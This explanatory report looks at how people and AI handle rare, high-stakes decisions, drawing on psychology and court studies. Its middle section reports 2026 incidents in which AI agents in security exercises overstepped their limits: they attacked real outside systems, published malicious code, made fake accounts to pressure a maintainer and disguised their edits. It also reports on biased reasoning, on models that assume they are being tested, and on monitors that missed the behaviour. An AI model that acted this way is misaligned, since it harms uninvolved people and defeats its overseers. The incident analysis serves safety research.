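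Becker and colleagues tested planted cases on a much simpler task, with students looking for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the ordinary displays contained a T. They then mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

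Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people check each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison, and planted cases could still be useful where a second reviewer would cost too much.

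The firm would first need a monitor to narrow the search. It would then have to plant about 200 dangerous actions a year, or four a week, for one in 20 of the monitor's 4,000 yearly alarms to be a real or planted danger. Without the monitor, it would have to plant more than 50,000 among all 1,000,000 actions to reach the same rate. The firm could also use the 200 planted cases to estimate how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions, to within about six percentage points if the true miss rate were 20%.

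But planted cases mainly help people find similar cases. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, the more often the researchers had planted a letter, the more students improved at finding it. Eye tracking showed that students had begun to look towards items that shared features with the planted letter, but did not search the displays more thoroughly. A reviewer trained on planted deletions might therefore get better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a confidential report being sent to a public site. Planting a case also requires already knowing that it is dangerous, which is rarely possible when the right answer is unclear.

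## What happened when AI agents met such decisions in 2026?

In 2026, several AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. In September, Anthropic assessed four of these incidents in enough detail to show what the agents knew and how they made their decisions. In all four, the agents faced something close to a rare consequential decision, because the situation seldom arose, a mistake harmed people who had nothing to do with the exercise, and the agents had mixed evidence about whether those people were real.

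Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents, all Claude models, were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look. When a model found an unfamiliar computer, it had to judge whether the machine was a legitimate target in the exercise or belonged to a stranger. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

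### What the four models did

Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious software in PyPI, a public library of code, and wait for its fictional target to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", as Anthropic reported in July. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took to be fake. It spent most of the session trying to publish the software, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed in order to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the software before PyPI removed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

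Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag, then discovered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise, and attacked it. This happened in four runs. In the one Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked elsewhere, reached the internet and ran many tests to find out whether the internet was real. Some results were confusing because a well-known public data store was missing and some replies were implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another contestant's target. Later,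 it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

The earliest incident, in January, involved a preliminary version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

In July, Anthropic described the first three of these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop, but warned against reading much into three isolated cases. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had also been at fault, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

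The decision to stop was also weak evidence of good judgment. Researchers restarted the research model from the moment it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If it had kept reasoning the same way throughout, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. Without the replays, one lucky outcome would have made this model look much safer than the others.

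### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic found two recurring faults. Models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were already doing (biased reasoning), and they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm (recklessness).

The main evidence of bias is that the same model judged the same information differently in a different setting. Researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was debating the question.

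This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. That statement was a good reason to suspect a simulation. Suppose it made the odds 99 to 1 against the internet being real, and each independent observation then doubled the odds that it was real. After seven observations, the internet would be slightly more likely to be real than simulated, and after ten it would be about ten times as likely. A sufficiently elaborate simulation could have produced all ten observations, and Mythos 5 kept supposing it was in one, but it never tested that idea systematically in nearly 1,900 actions.

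Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as evidence grew that the internet was real. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked it about this. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was near zero when the software went public.

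Recklessness concerns how a model acts when it is still uncertain. In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1% to 2%, or less, and continued. Even a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's system is a strong reason to stop when all the model could gain is a flag in an exercise.

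Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When researchers added signs of this just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of the replays with these signs, much as before. Telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

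Reminders worked best when they were recent. When Mythos 5 had just read an instruction to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the instruction came three turns earlier, it did so in 40%, and without a reminder it never did. A warning at the start of a very long job may therefore have little effect by the time an agent reaches the decision that matters.

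Opus 4.7 was more uncertain about its authority than about the facts, an ambiguity that the person running the exercise could have resolved with one sentence. When asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. But when researchers asked who had given that authorisation, it always conceded that nobody had. Further proof that the company was real did not change its actions. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

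The research model also behaved better when researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then abandoned the exercise in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

All of these experiments are limited by starting each replay partway through a run. A model that has already spent hours on an attack may continue partly because the earlier actions are in its context. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the responses and could not check them all by hand, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

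### What simulations can and cannot settle

Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and also set a task with no solution within its scope. It has since built one, in which another AI model simulates the internet.

A severely harmful action in this test means faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models clearly improved on Mythos 5, but three older ones, including Opus 4.7, had even lower rates, between 21% and 27%. Mythos 5 may therefore have been an unusually bad model in an uneven series.

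Anthropic is cautious about the absolute rates. The model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use would face an impossible task with such unclear limits.

A more basic difficulty is that in every run where a model caused severe harm, it had written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. No model caused severe harm after stating that both the computers and the people were real.

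The same test result can fit very different real-world risks. Suppose a model labels a simulated environment fake in 60% of runs, causes serious harm in half of those runs, and never causes harm otherwise. Its measured rate of harm is 30%. Suppose it would also cause harm in half the runs where it mislabeled the real internet as fake. Its rate of harm there would be 1% if it made that mistake in 2% of runs, but 30% if it made it in 60%. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because it uses only simulated environments.

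To close this gap, researchers would have to convince a model that the stakes were real when they were not, which becomes harder as models improve. Using real targets would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Replaying the original transcripts partly solves the problem because they contain real evidence from the internet, but the new model then has to continue from another model's earlier choices. At the point where the research model had stopped, Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of replays and Opus 5 in none.

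### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests between July 25 and 28. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, ten of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run.

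In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI noted that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance, and there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

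Nine out of 43 is about 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. That range is too narrow because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

Anthropic found seven runs with such behaviour among its 481 million transcripts. That rate makes the behaviour look far rarer, mostly because few of the other transcripts put a model in this kind of situation.

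AISI later investigated why the model acted this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run just before the model submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. Even when the summary contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

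A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 about such cases would have heard mostly good answers. The finding also seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which one clear statement was enough to block the original plan. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model had seen, while the British researchers put theirs in a longer summary of past work.

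### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would also attack outsiders. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's test counted a wider range of harmful actions, so its rates are higher.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
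|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both tests rank Mythos 5 worst by a wide margin. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations explain the later improvement differently. One attributes it to better training, the other to newer models more often recognising that they are being tested.

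Anthropic has some experimental support for the training explanation. Partway through Mythos 5's training, researchers copied the model and gave the copy more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks had a legitimate obstacle, and the model earned a reward only for accepting that it could not finish. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the model averaged 5.2 midway through training. The copy finished at 2.8, and the released version of Mythos 5 at 4.1.

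AISI's researchers doubt that anyone can yet distinguish better alignment from better recognition of tests. In their scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of newer Anthropic models. Anthropic's training experiment does not settle the question, because it also measured behaviour in simulations. Both explanations could be true, and the size of each effect is unknown.

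Newer models from other developers have not always done better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs across the 100 scenarios, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra also wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its real-world attack rate could be quite different.

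GPT-5.5's clean record is not entirely reassuring either. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. A model that holds back because of practical obstacles could become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts from outside the incidents and is allowing employees to share confidential information with it. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. Until METR reports its findings, the detailed explanations come from Anthropic, which trained the Claude models, and AISI, which is investigating its own security failure.

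### What isolation would have prevented

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking the connection before the models started would have been enough, without any advance in training. At AISI, where some internet access was useful, much narrower access could have blocked the same behaviour. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the models behave.

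In August, Anthropic set out other precautions for outside testers, including checking that each task can be solved and stating the task's limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies but the factual claim becomes false. In these incidents, the false claim gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

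Some of Anthropic's monitors would have caught the behaviour, but one that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

Isolation solves the problem only when an agent doesn't need to reach real systems. An agent that manages a company's bookings has to work with live data, and one that negotiates with suppliers has to contact real people. Even with limits on the damage it can do, such an agent may have to judge whether a particular action is acceptable.

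### How little feedback the harm produced

The affected organisations provided no useful warning, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. The January incident came to light only in August, and at least one of the others went undetected from April to July. During those months, Anthropic was training and releasing newer models without being able to learn from these mistakes. Its feedback latency could have been indefinite, because it might never have learned of the incidents without a deliberate search.

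Anthropic's account of how it chose the final version of Mythos 5 suggests how such gaps affect development. One version had trained on early tasks that taught it to accept obstacles, but Anthropic had weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. At the time, the company had plenty of everyday evidence about usability but very little about how either version would behave in situations like these. It is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

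Scarce feedback explains only part of the problem, because some feedback was plentiful but bad. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the environment was simulated. It was right about the simulation, and Anthropic suspects that such training may make models too ready to assume a simulation when they are unsure. But the behaviour became less common during training, and the company has not found a single root cause.

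Anthropic also suspects that learning to cheat on ordinary training tasks makes models more willing to cross boundaries elsewhere. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it on a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This version attacked in 38% of runs, and none of the eight released models tested did. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some rare failures by fixing common training tasks that reward cheating, because they have far more examples of those tasks than of the failures.

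## Do people decide unusual cases better than automated systems?

People also learn from seeing how their decisions turn out, so giving a rare, high-stakes decision to a person does not solve the shortage of feedback. An engineer who has carried out hundreds of deletions has probably learned what a dangerous one looks like, but few people have made hundreds of decisions like the 100 that the firm's agents face each year.

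### When experience produces good judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing schools of thought about expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well under pressure without comparing options. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, they were surprised that they mostly agreed.

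They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what happens next. The expert must also have practised long enough, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen enough fires to recognise them. Share prices offer no such signs, even to traders with long careers.

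Some rare, consequential decisions have valid cues. For example, a cloud provider's settings can show whether a storage volume holds live data, even if nobody at the firm has deleted such a volume before. Practice is much harder to get. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, although most skills take far less. If one person handled all 100 of the firm's decisions each year and spent an hour on each, reaching even 1,000 hours would take ten years. Many of the results would also arrive late or be hard to interpret.

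People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. A reviewer who blocks an agent's unusual actions may be misled in a milder way. When no disaster follows, blocking seems to have been right, even though most of those actions might have been harmless.

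Confidence is a poor guide to skill. Expertise is often patchy: weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. An excellent database engineer may feel as sure as usual when asked about an unusual contract. But Klein's research suggests that good experts often notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. Even if they don't know the answer, this gives them a reason to check rather than rely on intuition.

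### The broken leg

The best-known argument for human judgment comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist who spent decades showing its weaknesses. In 1954, he imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday, the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but the formula does not take injuries into account.

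But people also override the formula when there is no broken leg. Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays, an injury keeps the professor at home on ten, and an observer correctly overrides the formula on nine of those. On the other 990 Fridays, the formula is right 90% of the time, so each override lowers the chance of a correct prediction from 90% to 10%. About 11 of these overrides would, on average, cancel the benefit of the nine correct ones.

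This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but at the firm they are not. With the savings and losses assumed earlier, stopping an agent is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious mistake is above 0.3%, so a vague feeling that something is wrong can be enough to justify stopping an irreversible action. Overruling a monitor to let the agent continue requires more than 99.7% confidence that the action is safe, which a vague feeling that all is well does not provide.

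The original example is also weaker with modern AI, because a language model could read a note about the professor's leg and draw the obvious conclusion. A person still has an advantage when the model doesn't have access to the decisive fact, such as one mentioned in a phone call with a customer.

### Why formulas usually win

Meehl did not deny that clinicians could spot such exceptions, but he said someone should count how often they were right when they called a case different. In a later review of 136 studies, mainly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better in 63, people did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

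Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, who built a simple formula for each of 29 clinicians to imitate that clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same facts.

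Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that formulas beat people almost by definition once everyone agrees to score decisions on average. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the best prediction under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score is the rate at which the event happens. Past cases give a good estimate of that rate if the future resembles the past. A person can improve on that prediction only by using a fact that nobody recorded.

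Rare decisions have few similar past cases to compare them with. If one of ten similar decisions went badly, the observed failure rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and fairly stable conditions. Rare, consequential decisions often lack all three.

Having few past decisions to learn from is a reason to distrust a formula, but it does not make a person's judgment any better. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply to doctors who objected that every patient is unique. Hill said that if this were true, their experience with earlier patients would be no use either. Someone who has seen only the ten decisions a formula is based on can do better than the formula only by knowing something relevant from elsewhere.

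### Judges who overrode a risk score

Courts provide unusually good evidence on overrides because many judges see a risk score but can ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A formula based on age, criminal history and current charges recommended whether to release each defendant before trial. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

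A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests because more people are released. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the formula would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

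Missed court dates and new arrests were 2.4 percentage points more common than they would have been under the formula, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the formula left out, and less to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the evidence that better judges choose more relevant facts as suggestive, because the sample of judges was small.

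The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. A reviewer of rare decisions could easily make the same mistake, since one memorable failure may be their only example.

A firm that wanted to give its difficult decisions to its own equivalent of the successful 10% would probably have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges but could not reliably tell which judges they were, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge. One person deciding all of the firm's rare cases would need about six years to reach that number.

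Pressure on the judges did not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain defendants, but missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

### When an override is not a mistake

People sometimes override an automated recommendation because they have a different aim. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences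 were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants, who have a higher risk of reoffending. Using the score raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase was 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations. In a study that measured only reoffending, this leniency would look like poor prediction. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports that always following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

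Stevenson and Doleac expected judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, so some of the bail judges' apparent errors might also reflect their values. Angelova and colleagues answer this fairly convincingly by noting that the law allowed those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results were similar across age groups. Most of the bail overrides therefore look like prediction errors, while many of the Virginia overrides seem to reflect disagreement about the purpose of sentencing.

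Neither study analyzes unusual cases separately. Both cover thousands of fairly routine decisions, and a few of the overrides may have been justified by an unusual fact that the system didn't take into account.

### People and AI together

If people and AI make different mistakes, a combination might do better than either. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

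Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but newer ones have not reversed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the same work, covers 1,955 comparisons between people using AI and people working alone, and again finds that AI helps people. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI scored on average 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages are a weak guide to any particular kind of decision.

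One reason for the losses is that people follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

A better approach may be to have people and AI handle different cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by an AI model. Their AI checker searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate. Its confidence was the share of its valid answers that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority vote of human raters instead.

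| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People did worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences that were difficult for it. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

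Showing raters the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only its search results and quotations from sources helped when the AI was right, did no measurable harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This suggests that someone reviewing an agent's unusual decision should see the documents the agent relied on, but not its recommendation until they have formed a view.

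This is the closest test of the claim that people should handle the exceptions, but the cases it gave them were difficult, not necessarily rare. The low-confidence sentences made up 15% of the total, and raters could look up the facts. The method also works only if the AI has low confidence when it is wrong. The checker made about 236 mistakes, and more than half of them (about 125) never reached a person because its confidence was above the threshold. Mythos 5 might not have asked for help under such a rule either, because it put the chance that its target was real at 5% or less.

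### How people lose the skill

Practice made the human raters much more accurate. In a later round, individual raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% across all the sentences without help, up from 75.1% at the start. Jain and colleagues found that by then the AI's quotations no longer improved the raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

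Automation tends to take away the practice people need to handle unusual cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the hardest situations with less experience than before. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because operators would so rarely have to take over.

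*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish centres where experienced doctors had started using AI to find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

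Engineers at the firm who leave all routine storage work to agents may gradually forget what a normal deletion looks like. They would then find it harder to notice an abnormal one, and noticing those is the main way a person might help. They could preserve that ability better by doing a small share of the routine work themselves than by handling only the exceptions.

### What simulators can teach

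Airlines have the most experience of preparing people for events they may never face. Pilots regularly practise engine failures and stalls in simulators, where a mistake harms no one and they see the result immediately. This gives them the practice and feedback that real emergencies are too rare to provide.

The training can become too predictable, though. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their required regular training. The pilots responded well when each emergency came in the familiar way. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots. They had not practised recognising when each response was needed.

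Varied practice may help people decide unusual cases. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 pilots practise handling control problems, half in unpredictable, varied scenarios and half in a predictable series. The first group then did better in a surprise test. The study was small, but it suggests that a firm should rehearse rare decisions without warning and change the details each time. A weekly rehearsal would give a reviewer about 50 extra cases a year, half as many as the agents produce.

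Bainbridge noted that rehearsal is limited because nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Rehearsal also needs someone who can say afterwards what the right response was. It can teach a reviewer to check which customers a deletion would affect, but not how to weigh one customer's interests against another's.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem for a decision that nobody has rehearsed. A team describes its plan, imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down the reasons. This makes it easier for people to raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. A premortem takes too long for routine approvals but would be easy to do twice a week.

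### Which unusual cases favour a person

Whether a person or an automated system should do better depends on why the case is unusual.

| What makes the case difficult | Who is likely to decide better | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no access to a decisive fact | A person who knows it | A customer has asked by phone to keep some old records |
| Nobody has yet checked an available fact | Whoever checks it | A storage volume may hold live data |
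| Permission is unclear or values conflict | The person entitled to decide | A billing task seems to need wider access |
| The cues are weak, but there are many similar cases | A formula | A borrower may default |
| The cues are weak, and there are few similar cases | Probably neither | A rival state may or may not back down |

The case for people is strongest on questions of permission and values. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Even so, a tired reviewer's quick answer may poorly reflect what that reviewer, or anyone else affected, would want after thinking about it.

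Human judgment is weakest for long-range predictions. Kahneman and Klein recount that in Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than newspaper readers did. They attribute this to the events being too complex to predict, so a more experienced forecaster would not help much.

A firm can't rely on the agent to recognise which of these situations it is in. If the decisive fact is missing from everything the agent has read, it may treat the case as ordinary and have no reason to refer it to a person. The person who knows about the customer's phone call can then help only if something other than the agent's uncertainty, such as a rule about deletions, brings the decision to them.

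## Should such decisions stay human by default?

Under a human default, a person makes a given kind of decision unless there is specific evidence that an AI system can take it over. A small example is a rule that sends every deletion to an engineer, however confident the AI agent is. The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delegate, without assuming that people decide well. It settles who decides while nobody knows whether people or AI systems would do better, and finding out could take years for rare, consequential decisions.

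The opposite default would let an agent decide until someone showed that it decided badly. The two defaults lead to much the same result when evidence is plentiful, but when it is scarce, the choice of default usually determines the outcome. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues favour the human default in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, writing that wider autonomy for agents should be "earned rather than granted by default".

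### How much proof to ask for

By the earlier calculation, delegating a decision saves the firm $3,000 and a serious mistake costs it $1 million. If a person would never make such a mistake, delegation saves money as long as the agent makes one in less than 0.3% of decisions. If people make them too, the agent's error rate can be up to 0.3 percentage points above theirs before delegation loses money. The table shows how long a clean record the firm would need to be 95% confident that the agent is below that limit.

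| Decisions that people get wrong | Highest acceptable error rate for the agent | Decisions needed, with no mistakes | Time at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 998 | 10 years |
| 1% | 1.3% | 229 | 2.3 years |
| 5% | 5.3% | 56 | 7 months |

The downside of a human default therefore depends heavily on how often people get these decisions wrong. A firm that has never measured this error rate doesn't know which row applies to it, and measuring the rate takes as long for people as for agents.

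The firm also doesn't need to be 95% confident in a new agent before delegating to it. Suppose people get 1% of the decisions wrong, and the agent gets either 0.1% wrong (a good agent) or 5% wrong (a poor one). Delegating gains the firm $12,000 per decision if the agent is good and loses it $37,000 if the agent is poor, so delegation has the better expected result once the firm is about 76% sure that the agent is good. The firm should require more confidence if one mistake could bankrupt it, since later savings would come too late.

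### Reasons to start with people

The evidence for delegating decisions to AI is weakest where the stakes are highest, and people already have to show they are competent before they make dangerous decisions. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, objected that this authority had previously required years of education, supervised training, standardised tests and a licence.

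A medical licence is little evidence of how a doctor will handle a case that comes up once in a career, because licensing exams, like tests of AI, mostly cover known problems. But hospitals have long experience of how licensed doctors go wrong, and use second opinions and pharmacy checks to catch those mistakes. A newly released model may make mistakes that none of those checks would catch.

Copies of one model can also repeat the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 firms meet the same unfamiliar situation in the same week. If each relies on an employee with an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, about 50 firms will get it wrong. If they all rely on one model with a 5% chance of misjudging it, there is a 5% chance that they all get it wrong and a 95% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is 50 in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous failures could do far more than 20 times the harm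 of 50, especially if the firms were banks.

People share mistakes too, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A developer who learns of a model's mistake can correct it everywhere at once, whereas retraining 1,000 employees takes much longer. But faster correction does little good if all the decisions fall on the same day, or if the first victim takes months to notice the harm.

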